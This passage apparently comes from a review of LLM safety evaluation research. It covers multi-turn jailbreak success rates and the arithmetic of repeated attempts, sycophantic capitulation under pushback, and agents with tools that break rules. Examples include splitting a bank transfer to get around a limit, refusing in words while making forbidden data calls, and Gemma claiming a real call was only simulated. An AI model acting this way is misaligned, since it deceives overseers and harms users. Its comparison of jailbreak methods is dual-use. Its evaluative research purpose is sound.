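When a model doesn't understand a request and replies with nonsense, the reply is neither a refusal nor harmful. It therefore lowers both standard metrics, making the model look less safe by its refusal rate and safer by its attack success rate. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance", and their judge gives no credit for it. Dahir put such replies in a separate category and used the harmless requests to find out how well each model handled Somali.

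Incomprehension matters much less in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in low-resource languages only because it was confused, and found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of cases. Incomprehension also doesn't explain every failure in open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) confirms in 23 languages that these models' activations can still indicate that a request is harmful.

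### Harms specific to a place

An accurately translated prompt can still test the wrong thing. The Canadian team in the government exercise found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 well-translated prompts whose results differed unusually widely across languages. In 12 of them, the speakers found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers or a request that sounded less threatening in their language.

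Tests translated from English also miss harms that the original tests don't cover. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values. The Frontier Model Forum says that the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

Azime and colleagues therefore started from local situations, such as fraudsters posing as the UN refugee agency in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Native speakers checked that each situation was plausible and authentic. The English versions of the prompts keep the African setting, so the gap between the two versions comes from the language. But the dataset has no matching American situations, so it can't show whether the setting itself makes a model less safe.

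Lee and colleagues rewrote 670 prompts to vary both language and setting, with English and Korean versions of each prompt in an American and a Korean setting. Moving the setting to Korea lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, less than half the effect of switching the language to Korean. Two of the 14 models, both Korean, showed a clear interaction of 7 to 8 points, meaning that switching the language made less difference when the setting was already Korean. For those models, a test that only translated American scenarios would overstate how much safer they are in Korean.

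Lee and colleagues cite another benchmark, CAGE, that found the opposite effect of localisation. More attacks succeeded after its prompts were adapted to Korea. CAGE used a language model to generate its prompts and covered broader types of harm. *ROK-FORTRESS* mostly replaced American people, places and institutions with Korean counterparts and kept the original plot. This allows a clean comparison but limits the test to harms that already have an American version.

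## Conversations of many turns

Most of the tests described so far end after one reply. In a conversation, someone can spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless, so no single message gives the model a clear reason to refuse. A user can also push back against a good answer until the model abandons it. Both failures depend on earlier messages. A long conversation also gives an attacker more attempts, but anyone can get those by sending single prompts repeatedly. Studies of multi-turn jailbreaks often report one attack success rate that combines the effects of spreading out the goal, pushing back and making more attempts.

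### The arithmetic of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a multi-turn method succeeds 65% of the time within ten messages, and a single prompt succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who sent ten single prompts instead would also succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so the conversation may have added nothing. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of messages.

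Published comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks often don't isolate the effect of conversation length. The automated jailbreak in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% of the time within five. The paper attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to adapt and suggests that long conversations weaken a model's defences. But with five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. *M2S* (2025) cites an even less equal comparison, in which people holding conversations succeeded on over 70% of HarmBench requests and automated single-turn attacks succeeded on fewer than 10%. Those attackers differed in skill and effort as well as in the number of turns.

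The formula overstates the effect of repetition when some requests are harder than others. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. One attempt still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but ten attempts succeed on only about 45% of requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe such differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large $N$ this gives

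$$\text{attack success rate after } N \text{ attempts} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curve and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The rate rises slowly when $\alpha$ is small, which means that many requests almost never succeed. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

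They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to a prompt did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write jailbreaks. The random method was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

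If an attacker needs only one success, it makes sense to count a request as broken when any one of many attempts works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the opposite rule, under which every attempt must succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

### Five multi-turn jailbreaks under equal conditions

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks comes from the budget and the judge. It divided five published methods, all of which build up to a harmful request over several messages, into five parts each: the overall strategy, the writing of messages, the revision of messages that fail, the rules for retrying or stopping, and the judge. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, tested with 159 HarmBench requests.

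Each method first ran with its published settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target per request. Zhang and colleagues then limited every method to 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. They also replaced each method's own judge with a panel of three that had to agree. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack success rate on GPT-5 | Published settings | Smaller budget | Three judges | Smaller budget and three judges |
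|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo looks like the weakest method under the published settings but comes second under equal conditions. Across the four targets, the smaller budget lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 points and hardly affected Crescendo's. Foot-in-the-Door didn't need the large budget either, but it was scored by a lenient judge, and its success rate fell by 59 to 69 points when all three judges had to agree. Requiring agreement may be too strict, since a real success counts as a failure if any judge misses it. Even so, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o under the strictest conditions.

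To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other methods one at a time. How the messages were written made the most difference, while revision and the rules for retrying had moderate effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming do better because they write each message in response to the model's previous reply, whereas the other three methods plan their messages in advance. If so, a conversation gives an attacker useful information as well as more attempts, though an attacker can also learn from a series of failed single prompts.

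Varying the strategy mattered less. Repeating Crescendo's one strategy with some randomness in the wording eventually worked about as well as going through X-Teaming's list of strategies. Swapping parts one at a time can't reveal all the interactions between them, but a combination of the best parts beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 models.

All five methods are multi-turn, so the experiment can show which is strongest but not whether a conversation works better than a series of single prompts.

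### Conversations compared with single prompts

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, ran single-turn and multi-turn attacks against the same three open models. On HarmBench, the success rates were:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-turn method | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Best of four multi-turn methods without a specially trained attacker | 64.2% | 38.4% | 40.9% |
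| Multi-turn attacker trained by He and colleagues | 90.6% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Without a trained attacker, single prompts worked better than conversations on Qwen and Llama. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, single prompts succeeded on 3.8% of requests, while the best conversational method succeeded on 40.9%. The methods used different numbers of messages, which could explain part of this gap, but the single-turn method would need about 14 independent runs to reach 40.9%, and more if some requests are harder than others. A single-turn test would rank gpt-oss-20b as by far the safest of the three models, but the trained attacker did almost as well against it as against Llama.

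The trained attacker has another advantage because it practised on gpt-oss-20b and Llama before the test. Just one single-turn method in the comparison also used a trained attacker, and it succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to gpt-oss-20b.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that the number of turns matters. Its benchmark has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The paper compares these with single-turn jailbreaks that another program wrote for the same goals, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

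The equal number of attempts is misleading because Song and colleagues had trained models to write the conversations, tried the results on several target models, and kept the ones that usually worked. The single prompts came straight from the other program. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn scores also exaggerates the improvement, since some of those scores were probably low by chance. The benchmark does show that scripted conversations can work against models its builders didn't train against. With one attempt each, the conversations succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini about 75% or 80% of the time, depending on the judge.

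For another target, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the two judges gave rates of 83.3% and 26.6% for the same conversations. Human reviewers agreed with the first judge on 77% of replies and with the second on 13%. But the first judge also labeled as unsafe 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. Uncertainty this large could hide most effects of adding turns.

*MultiBreak* also shows why the simple formula for repeated attempts gives only a rough upper limit. By the second judge's count, the success rate against the DeepSeek model rose from 26.6% after one attempt to 66.5% after five and 77.9% after ten. The formula, which assumes independent attempts at equally hard requests, gives 79% after five and 95% after ten.

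Multi-turn attacks can also have a higher overall success rate because of a single kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, used nearly equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attempts. Extra turns raised the number of successful attempts in one category from 1 of 2,184 to 112 of 2,183, and made little difference in the others.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

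If harmful context builds up over a conversation, removing the early messages should make an attack fail. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), using conversations in which an attack had succeeded. They deleted messages from the start, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, and let the model write new replies. Then they looked for the shortest remaining sequence that worked about as well as the full conversation.

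For 111 successful five-turn conversations, that sequence was on average 51% as long as the full one, or about two and a half messages. In two-turn conversations, the average was 73% for one attack method and 68% for another. A two-turn conversation can only shrink by half or not at all, so these averages mean that the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. In those cases, the attack had used the conversation to find a message that also worked as a single prompt.

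Wei and colleagues point out that the deleted messages may still have helped the attacker find the later ones. The necessary history may also look shorter than it is, because each shortened version gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck.

He and colleagues made a similar measurement by removing one earlier turn at a time and asking the model to answer the final message again. In successful attacks, 52.9% of the earlier turns were redundant, while removing any one of the others made the reply safe. Chance has the opposite effect here, since a new reply may be safe for reasons unrelated to the missing turn. Both studies suggest that roughly half of a successful conversation is unnecessary, although they measure different things.

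A long history can even hinder the attacker. When Wei and colleagues let failed attacks continue for five more turns, one method gained an average of 8.8 points with the full history and 17.4 points with a shortened one. Part of the improvement came from going back to the most promising point, and finding the shorter history took extra runs against the model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's defences simply weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of that idea, in which the model's own earlier replies gradually move it away from refusing. Their argument is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result if the effect of a history depends on its content, and earlier refusals make later ones more likely.

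### Harmless users and hidden risks

Earlier messages can matter for safety even when nobody intends harm. If a user mentions cutting raw chicken on a board and three messages later asks about slicing tomatoes on it, a safe answer depends on the earlier message. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, contains 195 conversations of this kind, each with three or four user messages and usually some photographs. A model passes if it deals with the risk once there is enough evidence of it and never gives unsafe advice. A vague warning or an unhelpful refusal doesn't count as dealing with the risk.

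The 16 models they tested ranged from 2.9% safe (Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) to 92.7% (Claude Opus 5.5, which was also the judge). To see whether the conversation itself caused the failures, Deng and colleagues put all of the user's messages and images into one long message, in the same order. On average, safety fell by only 1.21 points, but the effect differed between models:

| Model | Change in safety when one message replaced the conversation |
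|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.50 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −2.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −9.40 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | −10.77 |

Seven models became safer and nine less safe. Many of the changes may be noise, since repeated runs of the original test often differed by two or three points. The drops of about 10 points in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two MiMo models are probably real. These models handled the risks better when the information arrived gradually. A researcher who tested only those three would conclude that conversations improve safety, but testing Gemini 3.5 Flash alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

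The single message also removes the model's intermediate replies. In a conversation, these replies give the model more opportunities to give bad advice, but also let it notice a risk early and mention it again later. The experiment changes both of these opportunities along with the number of messages.

The form of the evidence mattered more than the number of messages. When Deng and colleagues replaced the photographs with written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models became safer, and one improved by 30.6 points. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from misreading pictures rather than forgetting what the user said earlier.

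### Giving in to pushback

Users also put pressure on models without meaning to attack them, for example by doubting a correct answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked if they were sure, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. A reversal can be an improvement, however, if the first answer was wrong.

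Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both kinds of reversal. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, after which a user disagreed without giving a reason. If $a$ is the share of first answers that were right, $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandoned, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrected, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

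so pushback helps when $a$ is less than $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B, the result depended on how long a reply the model could write before giving its final answer:

| Maximum reply | First answers right | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

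With more room to reason, the model gave up more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. Counting only the abandoned right answers would have made longer replies look harmful. The benefit depends on the model's initial accuracy. With the same rates of abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, a model that got 90% of its first answers right would lose about 8 points of accuracy.

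*Not One Belief* (2026) tested models on short factual questions and found that challenging their answers without giving a reason made them abandon correct answers but did not get them to fix wrong ones. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and results may differ for other kinds of question.

Pressure in real conversations is usually less blunt. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who wanted something the facts didn't support, such as a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The simulated user sent five messages, adapting them to the replies. Another model judged whether the tested model stuck to the evidence, and its scores agreed moderately well with human scores.

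Eight leading models from 2026 gave in, flattered the user or otherwise departed from the evidence in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure, abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, occurred in a third of conversations on average. None of the models refused to change its mind when the user supplied good evidence.

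Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, and conclude that sycophancy builds up over turns. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would already put 80% of failures there, and a model can't abandon a position before it has taken one. The score also reflects the worst reply in the conversation, so a longer conversation has more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of failing, 41% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one failed reply. The failure rates are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to be difficult and favoured those on which one of the tested models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed.

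Much of this behaviour responds to simple instructions. A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in 110 other conversations, which tested whether models acknowledged users' feelings and circumstances, the same prompt raised its failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. Another prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt by hand to do well on their test.

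## The same request in chat and with tools

A model in chat can only produce text, but with tools it can also act, and it might then carry out a harmful request that it would refuse in chat. Researchers test for this with a paired design. They give the same model the same request and rules twice, once with text only and once with tools, and compare what it does. If nothing else differs between the two runs, any difference in behavior must come from the tools.

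### A transfer limit with and without a payment tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) applied this design to bank transfers. They told two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, not to transfer more than 1,000 dollars at a time and not to split larger sums to get around the limit. In one example, a user asked to transfer 2,000 dollars and called it an internal correction. The model declined in chat because of the limit, but when it had a payment tool, it sent 1,000 dollars twice.

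Across 1,500 runs, the models broke the rules at these rates:

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

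The paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in text, but only Llama did. In emergencies, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

The columns also measure different things. The text-only figures count replies that recommended something forbidden, while the figures with tools count attempted transfers, including those the software blocked. A chat model can't move money, so declining a transfer is also its only truthful answer. Part of the gap may exist because the models had no real opportunity to break the rule in chat. The study covers only fund transfers, so its highest rates may not carry over to other tasks.

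### Requests that models refuse in chat

Gupta and colleagues ran a broader test, with 2,304 prompts from finance, healthcare, education and law. Half were harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools and more pressure from the user. A judge model decided whether each chat reply was a refusal. A program checked each tool call against 20 rules, such as a ban on retrieving protected health data.

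Their main measure leaves out the requests that a model would have gone along with anyway:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The results for five open models are below. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap, ordinary wording | Gap, under pressure | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat, ordinary wording |
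|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The highest figure, 66%, is for one model under pressure. With ordinary wording, the gaps ran from 10% to 52%. All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat than on the others. Llama's rate was about half as high on the requests it had refused. For Qwen the difference was small, although it refused three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat.

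The bank experiment isolates the effect of tools more cleanly than these gaps do, because here the wording changed too. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts often specified which one to use. Some chat prompts also asked for things that no chat model can do, such as fetching a student's academic history and emailing it. Llama's figures are also uncertain because it made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment, but on 45% to 61% in the untreated runs of later experiments.

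Gupta and colleagues then tested whether restoring the internal refusal signal would fix the behaviour. Most unsafe calls remained in every model except Gemma. Where unsafe calls stopped, it was mostly because the models no longer called any tool. Only 3% to 9% of the unsafe calls became safe ones, and at least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe.

In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls, but it also removed 87% to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests. A weaker setting reduced the share of harmful requests on which Mistral made unsafe calls from 27% to 17%, without reducing its harmless tool use. The signal therefore affects whether a model acts much more than which action it picks. However, the experiment restored the signal along only one direction at one layer, and other parts of the model may contribute to refusal.

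### Refusing in words while making the call

A model with tools can produce text and a tool call in the same run, and the two may conflict. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often a model refuses in words while making the forbidden call. The models had tools in every run, so the study compares the text and tool calls within a run, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as comparing chat with tools.

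Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of the time in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for data the model wasn't supposed to access, most of them using a simple jailbreak, and two with legitimate requests. They combined these with three system prompts, two wordings and three levels of monitoring, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 17,496 runs. Of these, 17,420 gave usable records.

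A program checked the tool calls against fixed rules and searched the final reply for refusal phrases. A reply that revealed personal data didn't count as a refusal. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is

$$P(\text{forbidden call} \mid \text{refusal in words}) = \frac{\text{runs with both}}{\text{runs with a refusal in words}}$$

GPT-5.2 had the highest share of verbal refusals accompanied by a forbidden call. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. Under the same prompt, the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A system prompt that stressed safety lowered the shares to between 1% (Claude) and 31% (DeepSeek V3.2), but the six models still refused in words and made a forbidden call in a total of 219 runs.

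Some of these runs don't show a model saying one thing and doing another. The final reply comes after the tool calls, so a model might look something up, see that it is private and decline to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the lookup is already a violation.

Their monitoring may also have inflated the refusal count. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. A model whose lookup failed may truthfully report that it can't provide the data, and the phrase search could count that as a refusal. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call. Only 511 of these came from the two-thirds of runs without blocking, so they were about twice as common with blocking. Without blocking, they made up about 6% of the runs with a request for forbidden data.

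Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026) avoided the timing problem by looking for refusals written in the same turn as the tool call, before the model had seen any result. They gave seven small open models harmful requests, along with the address of a relevant web page and a tool to fetch it. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls. The share ranged from zero in Mistral-7B, which rarely called the tool, to 47% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a web page does little harm by itself, so these calls are less serious than retrieving a patient's record.

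In some cases the model may not understand that its call is real. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, Gemma declined to open a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, and insisted that it had only simulated the call. But the software recorded a working call that included privileged files. An agent set up to run such calls would have opened the file anyway.

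Nawal and colleagues also tested whether written refusals and tool calls share an internal cause. They strengthened or weakened the direction associated with refusing in text and compared the effect on tool calls with that of a random direction. The effect ranged from 71 percentage points fewer calls in Mistral-Nemo-12B to 12 points more in Qwen2.5-7B. The test could show little about three models because they almost always or almost never called the tool under the conditions tested. The link between refusing in text and not calling a tool is therefore partial and depends on the model.

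### Safe behaviour and inaction

Cartagena and Teixeira's main measure of safety is the share of runs without a forbidden call. It depends heavily on how often a model uses tools at all:

| Model | Safe, neutral prompt | Safe, safety prompt | Safe, prompt encouraging tools | No tool call, neutral prompt | Safe among runs with a tool call, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 74% | 24% |
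| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 14% | 11% |

With the neutral prompt, safe rates ranged from 21% to 80%, but among runs with at least one tool call they ranged only from 11% to 24%. If $n$ is the share of runs without any call and $s$ the safe rate among the rest, then

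$$\text{safe rate} = n + (1-n)\,s$$

because a run without a call can't contain a forbidden one. Out of 100 requests for forbidden data, Claude made no call for 74, only permitted calls for 6 and a forbidden call for 20. GPT-5.2 made no call for 22, only permitted calls for 9 and a forbidden call for 69. Dropping the runs without a call leaves 6 safe runs out of 26 for Claude and 9 out of 78 for GPT-5.2, so most of the difference disappears.

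Cartagena and Teixeira go too far in concluding that Claude did better mainly because it avoided tools, and that it wasn't much better at following the rules. These requests were for data the model shouldn't have touched, so making no call was usually the right response. Counting only runs with a call excludes most of Claude's successes and keeps all its failures. The narrow range does show that models seldom stayed within the rules once they started using tools on such a request. To tell good judgement from a general reluctance to use tools, we would need to know how often Claude called tools for legitimate requests. But the published results for those requests count only forbidden calls, and Claude made none in 648 runs.

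The safety prompt worked much the same way. It raised every model's safe rate by between 15 and 42 points, mostly because the models called fewer tools. With the prompt, GPT-5.2 made no tool call in 67% of runs, up from 22%. In the runs where it did call a tool, its safe rate rose only from 11% to 15%. For unknown reasons, DeepSeek used tools less when the prompt encouraged tool use, which made it safer.

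For weaker models, inaction is often just a failure to act. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action matters for safety, such as a payment page that appears while the agent is trying to download a song. A safe agent would ask the user before paying, and an unsafe one would tap the subscribe button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant has avoided harm without showing any judgement, so Tang and colleagues counted such cases separately. These are four of the eight models they tested:

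| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, but it avoided unsafe actions 90.5% of the time, so it would look almost as safe as Claude if only unsafe actions counted. Across the eight models, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.906) and only weakly with choosing the safe one (0.239).

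Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 cases. The average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the share of irrelevant ones rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Judged only by the share of unsafe actions, which is the usual measure, agents were about three times as safe when they couldn't see the screen. A "neither" action might still be sensible, because the researchers listed only one safe and one unsafe action for each moment. In 98 of the 2,390 "neither" cases, for example, the agent asked the user for confirmation. Counting those as safe raised each model's safe rate by at most 4.8 percentage points.

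The last column of this table corrects for inactivity better than excluding runs without a tool call. It counts a refusal as a safe action when refusing is the right response, and removes only the cases where the agent did nothing relevant.

An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, usually from what it already knew. A test that scored only its tool calls would have missed nearly all of those answers.

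### Possible causes

One explanation is that developers mostly use chat examples to train models to refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly shapes the words. Nawal and colleagues tested whether training on text alone can affect tool calls. They fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

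In three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Refusals learned in text can therefore carry over to tool calls. The other four models also called the tool less often for harmless requests, or produced broken output, so their results don't show whether refusals carry over. Nawal and colleagues ran the training only once per model. To find out whether the lack of tool examples causes the gap, researchers would have to train copies of a model on equal amounts of chat refusals and tool refusals and compare them. Nawal and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison.

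Another possible cause is the long block of tool descriptions in an agent's input. Pan and colleagues found that the code-like format of these descriptions weakens the refusal signal more than their length or content does (see the section on the refusal direction).

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by moving from chat to tool use in steps. They first added instructions to behave like an agent, without any tools. Then they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in prose. Finally they told it to act. These are the refusal rates for four of their eight models on harmful requests:

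| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Agent instructions alone had little effect. Making the tools visible produced between 23% and 62% of the total drop across the eight models, even though the researchers asked for an answer in prose. The instruction to act accounted for the rest. However, the scoring method also changed between conditions, which could explain some of the drop. A judge model labelled the replies when there were no tools, while a program checked for calls that the harmful task required when there were.

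The remaining drop points to a third explanation, that a safety-relevant fact influences a model less when the model chooses an action than when it writes a judgement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SameFact* with 300 pairs of situations. The two situations in each pair had the same task and the same proposed action, such as uploading a file, but differed in one fact, such as whether company policy allowed the upload. The researchers measured, in percentage points, how much that fact changed the model's response under three conditions. In the first, the model judged whether to allow the action. In the second, it had to take the action or stop. In the third, it continued the task and could also choose a different action.

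The fact affected judgements more than actions in all six models. For Qwen3.8-27B, its effect was 73 points when the model judged the action, 68 when it had to act or stop, and 42 when it continued freely. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the effects were 59, 36 and 2 points. When GLM judged the unsafe version, it blocked the action 59% of the time, but when it continued the task, it took the same action 98% of the time.

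A follow-up experiment tested separately how the choice was presented and which options were available. Presenting it as a checkpoint, where the model only had to make a decision, increased the effect of the safety fact in all six models, by 8 to 29 points. Limiting the options to acting or stopping increased the effect in three models, reduced it in two and barely changed it in one. The weaker influence of safety facts on actions therefore depends partly on how the software requests the action. That weaker influence can't be explained only by models acting instead of replying, because in a third of the harmful calls that Nawal and colleagues recorded, the model also wrote a refusal.

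## Scaffolds, compression and other changes made at deployment

Besides giving a model tools, companies may compress or fine-tune it, process many users' requests in one batch, or put it in a scaffold with its own prompts. Published safety scores usually describe the model before these changes. Batching seems to alter about one decision in 600, while fine-tuning on harmless data has doubled the success rate of jailbreaks against one model.

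### The same questions through four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 questions to six models, with and without a scaffold. The study came out in March 2026, and the figures here are from the revised version of October. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each question went through four setups:

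- **Direct:** the model reads the question and replies once.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt. It used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model checks the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original, and a final call combines their answers with the original question in view.

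The questions came from four benchmarks. Three are multiple choice: BBQ has questions about short passages that invite stereotyping, TruthfulQA tests for common falsehoods, and in a sycophancy set users state their views before asking a question. The fourth mixes 375 harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, which the model should answer, with 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse. "Safe" therefore means something different in each row below. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

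| Benchmark | Safe replies, direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All questions | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

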